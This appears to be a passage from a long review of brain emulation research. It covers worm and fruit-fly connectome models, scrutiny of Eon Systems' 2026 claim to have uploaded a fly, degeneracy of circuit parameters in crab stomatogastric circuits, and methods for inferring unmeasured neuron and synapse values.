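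Lifelike movement can also come from very crude models. A robot controlled by the worm's wiring diagram drew wide publicity in 2014, but Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, pointed out that its builder seemed to have set every connection to either +1 or −1. He proposed a better test, based on worms' ability to learn that a certain temperature means food without growing new neurons. Researchers could train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan both groups, and check whether each simulated worm responded as its original had and could go on learning. A model that passed would meet much of Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an individual emulation. No model described here has come close to passing, because each represents a generic worm or was fitted to recordings that contain no such memory.

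### A plan to measure every neuron

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Baker and colleagues think the missing ingredient is a dataset collected for simulation. The 37 researchers praise OpenWorm but conclude, "Data was the limiting factor all along." Earlier experiments had mostly recorded activity without perturbing it.

They want to find an input-output function for every neuron and muscle cell that predicts its activity from its own recent activity and that of the cells that influence it. The function covers every route of influence, including synapses, electrical connections and neuropeptides, so the modeller doesn't have to separate them. They could then connect all the functions to a model of the body and its surroundings and run the complete simulation. They compare this to simulating a microprocessor from its transistors, as the Visual6502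 team did, except that researchers must first find the cells' rules by experiment.

Researchers can activate some neurons in one worm and others in the next, then pool the results, because every neuron has a name and a counterpart in every other worm. They can't do this in mice, and a single neuron in the mouse cortex receives input from thousands of others.

Under the proposal, automated equipment would move paralysed worms through narrow channels and line up ten at a time under a fast microscope. To avoid the expense of aiming a laser at single cells, the researchers would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive. A flash of light over the whole animal would then activate a random set of neurons, usually one to three. The 10–15% of worms with no light-sensitive neurons would serve as controls. After the recordings, expansion microscopy would map the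 wiring and key molecules of some of the worms.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that one such setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons they count. But any two given neurons would both be light-sensitive in only about one worm in 22,500, so each pair would come up about twice a year. Three given neurons would all be light-sensitive in only one worm in 3.4 million. Researchers would therefore have to use the fitted model to predict the effects of larger combinations from data on smaller ones, and that will succeed only if neurons combine their inputs in fairly regular ways.

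The group also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the fitting would take 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, which the paper misstates as 250 days. In a test on an artificial network of 100 neurons, adding perturbations reduced the prediction errors much more than recording for longer did. The artificial network was easier to model than a worm because it was linear, meaning that the effects of its inputs added up.

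Even a successful model would not copy a particular animal, because the researchers would judge it by whether a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms varied in the same way as a group of real ones. It would also fall slightly short of Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic emulation, which requires learning. The researchers leave learning out of their minimum goals because their recordings would last only minutes.

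Researchers can't apply the method directly to people, because a human cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs. Like Zanichelli and colleagues, Haspel and colleagues hope instead to learn rules from the worm that will help interpret scans of larger brains. Two members of the group, Boyden and Kording, have since renewed the call for whole-worm measurements in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. They want researchers to run several kinds of experiment on the same animal and to collect data from many animals.

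### Effort, instruments or theory

There is some evidence that too few people tried. Nemaload ended after raising roughly a tenth of what it needed, and OpenWorm relied on data that other laboratories had collected for other reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. The lack of a worm emulation since 1986 is therefore much weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because nobody was running the necessary experiments for most of that time.

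More money in 2012 probably wouldn't have been enough. Dalrymple says he was overconfident, given the microscopes and machine learning of the time. For decades, researchers had to attach electrodes by hand to measure a neuron's electrical properties, and Asterisk reports that they could manage about three neurons at once. Much better calcium indicators arrived between 2013 and 2015, a faster type of microscope in 2015, and the colour-coding system that identifies each neuron in 2021. Even then, as *TWISP* explains, the usual combinations of indicators and light-sensitive proteins were poorly suited to measuring signals across the whole nervous system, so Leifer's laboratory had to engineer a new strain of worm. With these tools, a team of four produced the atlas. This sequence is the best evidence that instruments were the main obstacle.

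The atlas also contains the best evidence that something besides measurement was missing. Even if OpenWorm's modellers had known the exact strength of every synapse in 2013, they would probably still have built the wrong model, because they wouldn't have known that neuropeptides could carry fast signals between unconnected cells. Bargmann and Marder had been right to warn that the wiring diagram left such things out. The atlas team discovered this signalling by activating neurons and comparing normal worms with mutants. The discovery was about how the worm's neurons communicate, and the team didn't need a theory of what its brain computes to make it.

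Two observations make it more plausible that emulation needs new theory. The wiring diagram was a poor guide even in the mutants, so fast peptide signals can't account for the whole mismatch. And if one neuron's response to another can change sign between trials, a model needs to represent whatever internal state causes the change. Recording more of the worm for longer might reveal that state, but neuroscientists might be unable to interpret the recordings without an idea of what the state is for, as Frégnac and Laurent would expect.

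The proposal from Haspel and colleagues would be a good test of this. If a model fitted to their data correctly predicted the effects of untested combinations, the worm would be a clear case of measurement succeeding without a theory of the whole. If the model failed despite nearly complete data, the case for theory would be much stronger. Until someone runs the experiment, the evidence from the worm favours missing instruments over missing theory as the explanation, with too little effort also contributing to the delay.

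It is unclear how far this applies to mammals. Randi and colleagues note that signals that spread by diffusion may especially suit an animal as small as a worm, and could be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain. A mammal's connectome might therefore miss fewer fast signals than the worm's does. But nobody can test this by activating a mammal's neurons one by one and recording all the others.

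## The fruit fly: how much a simple model built on the wiring can predict

Wiring has predicted function better in the fruit fly than in the worm. In 2024 researchers modelled a whole fly brain using the same simple rule for every neuron, and the model correctly predicted many of the cells that make a fly feed or groom. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who worked on the fly connectome, sees such models as the start of a new field, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Eon Systems used the same model in its virtual fly of March 2026, but the evidence for its claim to have uploaded the animal was much weaker than the evidence for the model's predictions.

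### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain. The finished map has about 140,000 neurons, and the release they used had 127,400. They modelled each one as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs like the integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier, but whose voltage drifts back to a resting level when no input arrives. For neuron *i*,

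*dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T*,  *dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ*.

Here *vᵢ* is the neuron's voltage, *V₀* is the resting voltage (−52 millivolts), and *gᵢ* is the combined recent input from other neurons. *T* (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage responds, and *τ* (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. When neuron *j* fires, *gᵢ* changes after 1.8 milliseconds by

*wⱼᵢ = nⱼᵢ × sⱼ × W*,

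where *nⱼᵢ* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, *sⱼ* is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is the same for every synapse in the brain. If *vᵢ* reaches −45 millivolts, neuron *i* fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

The team set *W* to 0.275 millivolts. With these values, one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses have to act at almost the same time to make a resting neuron fire.

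The connectome supplied the synapse counts. The signs came from software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images of its synapses. The team treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. They took the voltages and time constants from earlier studies, which left *W* as the only free parameter. They chose its value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made one feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum.

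The model leaves out a lot, including the shapes of neurons, electrical synapses, neuromodulators and hunger. Its neurons are also silent until the experimenter activates some of them, but many real neurons fire all the time.

### Predicting feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on having a large network of simple neurons.

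The team then activated or silenced one cell type at a time in the model and compared the results with living flies, in which they could do the same with light. Some comparisons used results they already had. They ran new experiments for the others, including all those on water and a screen of 106 cell types.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar will respond | 10 of 10 |
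| Activating each of those ten will make MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of five types needed for the sugar response will cut MN9's firing by more than 20% | 3 of 5 |
| Silencing each of six types will weaken the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing each of five other types will not | 4 of 5 |
| Activating each of 106 cell types will, or won't, make the fly extend its proboscis | 101 of 106 |

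One prediction contradicted earlier work, which suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but not strongly enough to block the response to a lot of sugar. When the team activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but flies still responded to a solution 20 times stronger. Activating the neurons that sense bitterness blocked the response to the strong solution too, as the model had predicted.

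Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had used the feeding circuit to choose *W*. Flies clean their antennae when something disturbs certain sensory neurons in them. When the team activated these neurons in the whole-brain model, the cells that responded included members of all four groups that earlier experiments had linked to this behaviour.

Two sets of antennal neurons connect directly to one of those cells, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first set would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the effect of the second set. A researcher who counted only direct synapses would probably have expected both sets to activate the cell strongly.

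### What the 91% and 95% figures count

Eon popularized two figures for the model's accuracy. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Human Progress' repost of an announcement by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, reports that the brain model predicted "motor behavior" with 95% accuracy.

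Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the brain model's predictions by experiment, and 91% agreed with the results. These were mostly simple predictions about the feeding circuit, such as whether a cell type would respond to a taste or make the fly extend its proboscis. The 95% figure probably comes from the screen alone, since 101 out of 106 is 95%. Neither figure measures how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

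The screen's score is less impressive than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 cell types made the fly extend its proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Of the 11 types it predicted would be triggers, 10 were, while 11 types picked at random would have included one or two. Accuracy on the 58 predictions outside the screen was 84%, which is a better guide to how well the model works.

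Even 84% looks far better than the worm simulation's score, but the two tests were different. The worm researchers scored predictions of how strong each response would be. Shiu's team asked mainly whether a cell would respond or matter at all, in two well-studied circuits, and warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be right. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tests rather than between the animals.

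### Where the simple model fails

Chemistry probably explains some of the model's errors. Activating a cell type called Usnea makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, so they suppressed, only in Usnea, a gene that cells need to process them. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

The model also failed to predict the effect of a type of neuron called Phantom, which inhibits other cells. The model's neurons start out silent, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing, so Phantom had no effect. In a living fly, Phantom may work by inhibiting a second inhibitory cell, which would allow the feeding circuit to become active.

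The predictions depended more on the signs of connections than on their exact strength. Raising or lowering *W* by 30% left accuracy at 85% or more. The sign assumed for glutamate mattered much more. Glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, and researchers can't yet tell which across the whole brain. When the team treated it as excitatory, the inhibitory effects of bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared, and the share of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

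These tests also covered only a small part of the brain, since even the strongest sugar input activated just 455 of the 127,400 neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers a possible reason the model could still succeed. Its mathematical analysis of the wiring suggests that activity in the fly brain is best described by small groups of neurons, where each group has little effect on the others, though only perturbation experiments can confirm this. If that is right, a model could be accurate about feeding and badly wrong elsewhere.

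### Learning the missing values from a task

Shiu's team gave every synapse the same strength. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They let strengths vary between synapses and found them by training a network with that circuit's wiring to detect motion.

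Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The team assembled the wiring from partial maps rather than copying one particular fly's, and repeated the same pattern across 721 columns, each corresponding to one facet of the eye. All neurons of a type shared a resting voltage and a response time. Synapses from one type to another all had the same strength, so a connection with ten synapses was twice as strong as one with five. That left 734 unknown values, compared with well over a million if the team had known nothing about the wiring.

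The network received video clips and had to estimate the direction and speed of motion in each part of the image. A second, smaller network turned the simulated neurons' activity into these estimates. It used only their activity at that instant, so any comparison between one moment and the next had to happen in the wired network. Software then adjusted the 734 values to reduce the error in the estimates, without using any recordings of real neurons.

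The team trained 50 such networks from different starting values and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. Taken together, the networks had the right preference for all 32 cell types in which researchers had measured it. They also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, as detectors of motion in particular directions, and predicted that the cells feeding into them would not be selective for direction.

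When the team kept the wiring but gave the unknowns random values, the networks still predicted the cells' preference for light or dark accurately but did badly on direction. The wiring and the signs of its connections were therefore enough to determine the light or dark preference, but direction preference also depended on values that the map doesn't contain. Networks trained on the task with only the average connections between cell types also predicted activity poorly, so training didn't make up for poor wiring data.

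Even with the right wiring and the right task, training sometimes found the wrong solution. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. Some of the 50 networks reproduced this, but in others T4c preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than 0.4%, so task performance barely distinguished a correct model from one with its motion detectors reversed. A single recording of T4c in a living fly would rule out the wrong networks and correct the models' predictions for two of the cell types that feed into it.

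This method needs more theory than Shiu's. Shiu's team had to know only which neurons sense sugar or touch and which ones drive the response. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their network only because earlier research had established that the circuit detects motion. Frégnac and Laurent had wanted large simulations to start from this kind of hypothesis about function, but for most parts of a brain, nobody can yet specify a suitable task to train a network on.

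### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In his announcement of 8 March 2026, Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal". He thought it remarkable that the fly worked with only a graph of connections, synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire rule. He acknowledged that it couldn't form long-term memories.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the company had combined existing parts. These were Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had based on an X-ray scan of a fly. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

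1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from those neurons.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into commands. One type sets forward speed, two control turning, and others start grooming or feeding.
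4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the output neurons in step 3 are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon used a handful. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn these signals into movements of each leg. Eon's fly had no nerve cord and instead moved its legs using controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate walking flies. Eon compared this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

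The company acknowledged much of this. It wrote that the links between brain and body were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand", and that the visual activity was "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour. It also warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

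Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist and long-time advocate of preserving brains for later uploading, called the video misleading. He argued that in a real upload, all 100,000-plus neurons would behave as they do in a living fly doing the same thing. He thought the field mainly lacked a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. Experiments are beginning to fill it in, but he expected the work to take many years, possibly decades. Hayworth was therefore asking for models of the brain's components, based on measurements laboratories know how to make, rather than a theory of the fly's mind.

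Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in degrees. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston objected that, by this standard, Shiu's model was a partial upload before Eon did anything with it, and so was every other model that uses anatomical wiring.

### Telling a brain model from a script

Zeleznikow-Johnston also pointed out that a few lines of code could have produced much the same video by making the simulated fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The code would only have to select from movements that the body's software already supplied. The Carboncopies Foundation noted that the virtual world may have made even this choice easy by offering only one sensible action at a time.

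Other virtual flies show that lifelike movement depends little on a brain map. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly's body the brain of a worm. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the body into the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, and the virtual fly walked very much like a real one.

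Brunton and colleagues never adjusted the worm's connections, so all the learning happened in the network that translated its signals. They thought a randomly wired network would have worked just as well but didn't test one. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked for that comparison. One also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking.

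Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter that a random network might have worked in Eon's fly too. Eon could test this by replacing the brain model, first with a shuffled connectome and then with a script, while keeping the body, controllers and virtual world the same. If the fly still walked, groomed and fed at the right moments, the original fly's behaviour would not be evidence that its brain model was accurate.

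Perturbations would distinguish the brain model from a script more clearly. Researchers can silence a cell type in the model and in living flies and see whether the same behaviour disappears, but a script has no cells to silence. A script would also lack the rule that Ir94e neurons block the response to weak sugar but not strong sugar, unless someone had already discovered this and written it in. Shiu's model predicted the effect from the wiring before anyone had tested it. The 2024 experiments are therefore much better evidence for the brain model than the 2026 video, even though they involved no virtual body.

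Carboncopies proposes a stricter test that compares the activity of all the model's neurons with activity in a living fly, during a task and at rest. The comparison could include the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons around which a peak of activity moves as the fly turns. A script that only chose between walking, grooming and feeding would not reproduce this activity.

### Models built on newer maps

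Eon had to improvise the link to the body partly because the FlyWire map ends at the neck. Two maps published in 2026 include the nerve cord. *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reported the first, of a female with about 160,000 neurons, in June. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presented the second, of a male.

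The male map contains about 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million synaptic connections. Because the map keeps the connection through the neck intact, modellers can follow signals from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs, instead of choosing a few descending neurons and translating their activity by hand.

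Within two weeks, people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly had trained it on a single track of the music game, and the fly made little use of what it saw. Other creators had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own values, so the fly's wiring explained little of the result.

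Mineault considers a full loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem. Like earlier connectomes, the male map lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the neurons. Brunton and colleagues point out that, to connect the brain to a body, researchers still have to match thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles, and that virtual bodies don't yet have realistic muscles.

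### Learning, and the step to mammals

Neither of the 2024 models can learn. Shiu's simulations lasted one second each, with every connection fixed. Lappalainen's team trained their network to find unknown values, not to model how flies learn. Real flies remember, and they respond differently to the same food depending on hunger, mating and recent experience. The fly models are not a test of whether a brain scan can recover anything the animal learned.

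They haven't tested whether a model can capture an individual either, so for now success in the fly is evidence about emulating a typical member of a species. FlyWire came from one fly, and Shiu's team checked their predictions in others. This worked because flies' brains are so alike. Just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are specific to males or take a different form in females, and 12% differ in their wiring, according to MRC LMB. Januszewski and Jain expect two complete maps to let researchers begin to see how individuals vary in the parts that the sexes share.

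The similarity between flies also makes the component models easier to find. Researchers can breed flies in which light activates a single cell type, and repeat an experiment on as many animals as they need. The neurons in the male map belong to 11,710 types that researchers can recognise across flies. Even if every type followed a different rule *fₖ*, laboratories would have to find about 11,700 rules rather than one for each of the 166,700 neurons.

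The same shortcuts may not work in mammals. Mineault writes that wiring drives function in flies, whereas learning accounts for much of it in the mammalian cortex. Two cortical cells of the same type can have had different experiences, and an animal's memories may depend on differences in strength between their synapses. Shiu's team gave every synapse in the fly's brain the same strength and still predicted feeding well. A model of a mouse's cortex built that way might keep the general layout of its circuits but lose what the mouse had learned.

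## Whether the values a wiring diagram leaves out can be determined

A connectome leaves out the strength of each synapse, how much input a neuron needs before it fires, and how many ion channels of each kind the neuron has. Ion channels are protein pores that let charged atoms cross the cell's membrane, and they largely determine how its voltage responds to input. Shiu's fly model treated all neurons and synapses alike, so it didn't need these individual values, but an emulation of a particular animal probably would.

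Very different values can produce the same behaviour, so modellers who adjust a model until it acts like the animal may still not find the animal's actual values.

### Two neurons with the same responses

Suppose a neuron responds to an input *x* with

*g(wx − t)*,

where *w* is the strength of its synapse, *t* is its threshold, and *g* is its gain, meaning how steeply its response rises with input. One neuron has *g* = 2, *w* = 3 and *t* = 1. Another has *g* = 1, *w* = 6 and *t* = 2. Both give 6*x* − 2 for every input, so an experimenter who only varied the input and recorded the response could never tell them apart. Now suppose a chemical raises *t* by 1 in each. The first neuron gives 6*x* − 4 and the second gives 6*x* − 3.

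Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when many settings of a system produce the same behaviour. Here any positive gain *g* produces the same behaviour, as long as *w* = 6/*g* and *t* = 2/*g*. The chemical lowers the response by *g*, so if an experimenter sees it fall by 2, then *g* is 2, *w* is 3 and *t* is 1. Measuring the synapse's strength *w* directly would also give the other two values, because *g* = 6/*w*.

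The experimenter can work out these numbers from the perturbation only if they know how far the chemical raised the threshold. Otherwise, a fall of 2 could come from a gain of 2 and a threshold rise of 1, or from a gain of 1 and a threshold rise of 2. A model with the wrong settings could also pass every test until the brain's chemistry changed, as it constantly does in a living animal.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

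The best evidence that real circuits are degenerate comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, the small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits, which has 13 neurons in crabs, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell (PD, LP and PY) repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in that order. These bursts drive muscles that help digest food. Researchers know the circuit's wiring and can recognise the same cells in every animal. The circuit also keeps producing the rhythm in a dish.

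Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's values had to be set. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controlled the receiving cell. They also chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, each with a different mixture of ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, which shared the same wiring diagram.

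About 4 million of these, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept only the circuits that fell within the lobsters' range on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2% of the original set.

The successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength the team had tried, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the full range.

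The values still matter, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. Many values can work, but only in the right combinations. Some circuits with identical synapses produced completely different rhythms because their neurons had different ion channels.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models could show how real circuits are built. A circuit that works in a simulation might never occur in an animal. Prinz and colleagues had pointed out that a real circuit also has to work under many different neuromodulators, which could rule out some of their solutions.

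Measurements in animals support a more modest version of the claim. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that Marder's group measured several ion channel conductances (how readily current flows through each kind of channel) in neurons that it could identify in every crab. Each conductance varied two- to sixfold between animals. That is far less than the hundredfold range among the working models' synapses, but enough that one crab's values are a poor guide to another's.

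Averaging across animals can make the problem worse. Marder describes a set of 164 model neurons that each fired a single spike per burst, although their conductances differed widely. A model neuron built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst. Modellers who gave every cell the average values for its type could make the same mistake across a whole brain.

### Heating circuits until they fail

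If crabs' circuits differ beneath the same rhythm, a large enough disturbance should reveal it. Heat is a good test because it speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts. Biologists describe this with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C:

*R(T) = R₀ × Q₁₀^((T − T₀)/10)*,

where *R₀* is the rate at a reference temperature *T₀*. Suppose two processes balance at 11 °C, one with a Q₁₀ of 2 and the other with a Q₁₀ of 3. By 31 °C the first runs four times as fast and the second nine times as fast, so they no longer balance. The temperature at which this stops the rhythm should depend on the circuit's other values.

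Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, tested circuits from 32 crabs that had lived at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks. They removed each crab's stomach nervous system and warmed it in steps from 7 °C to as high as 31 °C. Up to 23 °C, the circuits responded almost identically. The rhythm became about four times faster, and each cell kept its place in the cycle.

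Above 23 °C the circuits began to behave differently from one another. In some, LP fell silent while the other cells carried on. In others, PD and LP stopped and PY fired continuously. Some switched between a normal rhythm and none, and a few kept a strong rhythm all the way to 31 °C. Cooling restored the rhythm, so the heat had not destroyed the cells. When the team heated one circuit to 31 °C a second time, it failed in much the same way, which would be expected if the failure depended on that circuit's own values.

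Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, found similar differences in a smaller part of the circuit. They used a drug to isolate the three cells that set the pace, and heated 14 of these three-cell pacemakers. Three kept speeding up until 31 °C, seven stopped, and four levelled off or slowed down. They also built simple mathematical models of the pacemaker. Models that behaved almost identically at 11 °C could behave very differently when heated, and their values at 11 °C determined how they failed.

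Other hidden differences come from an animal's past. Crabs that Tang and colleagues had kept in warm water had the same rhythm at moderate temperatures as those kept in cold water, but their rhythm withstood more heat. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that a circuit from a wild crab, recorded after the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012, kept its rhythm at 35 °C. Chemical stress can also have lasting effects. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, PD neurons exposed to extra potassium looked normal once it was gone, but their response to the next dose had changed. A model fitted only to their normal activity would not predict the changed response.

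Heating shows that circuits differ but doesn't identify the values responsible, because it changes everything at once. A model of one crab would still have to reproduce the way that crab's circuit fails. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, made such failures easier to compare. They used recordings from 426 crabs, under conditions that included changes in temperature and acidity and the loss of neuromodulators, and divided them into almost 95,000 segments of 20 seconds. Software grouped segments with similar firing patterns, and the team classified these as a regular rhythm or one of several kinds of failure.

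The crab circuit also gives some idea of which values a modeller most needs to get right. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the circuit with similar rhythms but widely different values. Each model had 27 conductances inside its three cells and seven at its synapses. The team changed either the cells or the synapses by random amounts and checked whether the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes inside the cells.

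Electron microscopy shows synapses well and ion channels poorly, which is a problem for anyone using a connectome to model a circuit that depends heavily on its ion channels. But the pyloric circuit is driven by cells that burst on their own, and circuits without such pacemakers may depend more on their synapses.

### Recording some neurons to predict the rest

Measuring *w* was enough to distinguish the two neurons in the worked example. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Nature Neuroscience, 2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar examined whether the same approach works for a whole network.

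Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used pairs of artificial networks. One, the "teacher", stood for a real brain with a mapped connectome. The other, the "student", had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its neurons, such as gain and bias, which acts like a threshold. Software adjusted these properties in the student until its neurons' activity matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons. The researchers then checked whether the student also predicted the activity of the teacher's other neurons. Two of the teachers used wiring from real flies, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from the internal compass of adults.

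Given the connectome and recordings from only a small number of neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the other neurons well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. One reason is that the connectome leaves far fewer values to determine. A network of 1,000 neurons could have a million connection strengths, but if those are known, only 2,000 values remain, a gain and a threshold for each neuron.

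The minimum number of neurons that experimenters have to record depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If combinations of the same ten patterns describe a network of 1,000 neurons and another of 100,000, the larger one shouldn't need more recordings. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record next.

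This is encouraging for mammals, where recordings cover about 1% of the brain at best. But an animal watching a screen with its head held still probably uses fewer patterns than one moving about freely, so a recording that was sufficient for it might not be sufficient for a freely moving animal.

The method also relies on conditions that real brains may not meet. Teacher and student were both artificial networks, so the student started with a suitable kind of component model. A biologist studying an unfamiliar neuron might not have one. The wiring diagram must include every important route between neurons. The worm's diagram apparently leaves some out, since Randi and colleagues still got poor predictions after fitting the strengths of all the mapped connections.

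Errors in the strengths would also cause problems. In the worked example, someone who thought *w* was 6 instead of 3 would calculate a gain of 1 and a threshold of 2. Their model would match every ordinary recording but respond wrongly to the chemical.

Recordings of perturbed activity can reveal such mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that cortical models fitted to recordings differed in how well they predicted the effects of controlling neurons with light. Training a network on a task has the same weakness as passive recording. Lappalainen and colleagues found that some of their fly networks solved the task with a motion detector reversed.

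### Estimating a synapse's strength from its structure

For large brains, researchers would have to get most of the values from the scan. Synaptic strength is the most promising case. Physiologists often write the average strength of a connection as

*S = n × p × q*,

where *n* is the number of sites that can release a packet of transmitter, *p* is the chance that a site releases one when a spike arrives, and *q* is the effect of one packet. An image may give a good idea of *n*, but *p* is a matter of what the synapse does when it is working.

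This may explain why some older experiments found little relationship between structure and strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes recordings by Markram and colleagues from pairs of neurons in rat cortex, where the strength of connections varied 20-fold but was only weakly related to the number of synapses. Simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in the chance of release.

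*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, by Holler and colleagues, reports a much clearer link between synapse size and strength in mouse cortex, which suggests that size carries information that a simple count loses. The link doesn't show how *p* changes as a synapse is used, though. Kevan Martin, one of the researchers, said in a University of Zurich statement that synapses can regulate their signals more dynamically than scientists had thought.

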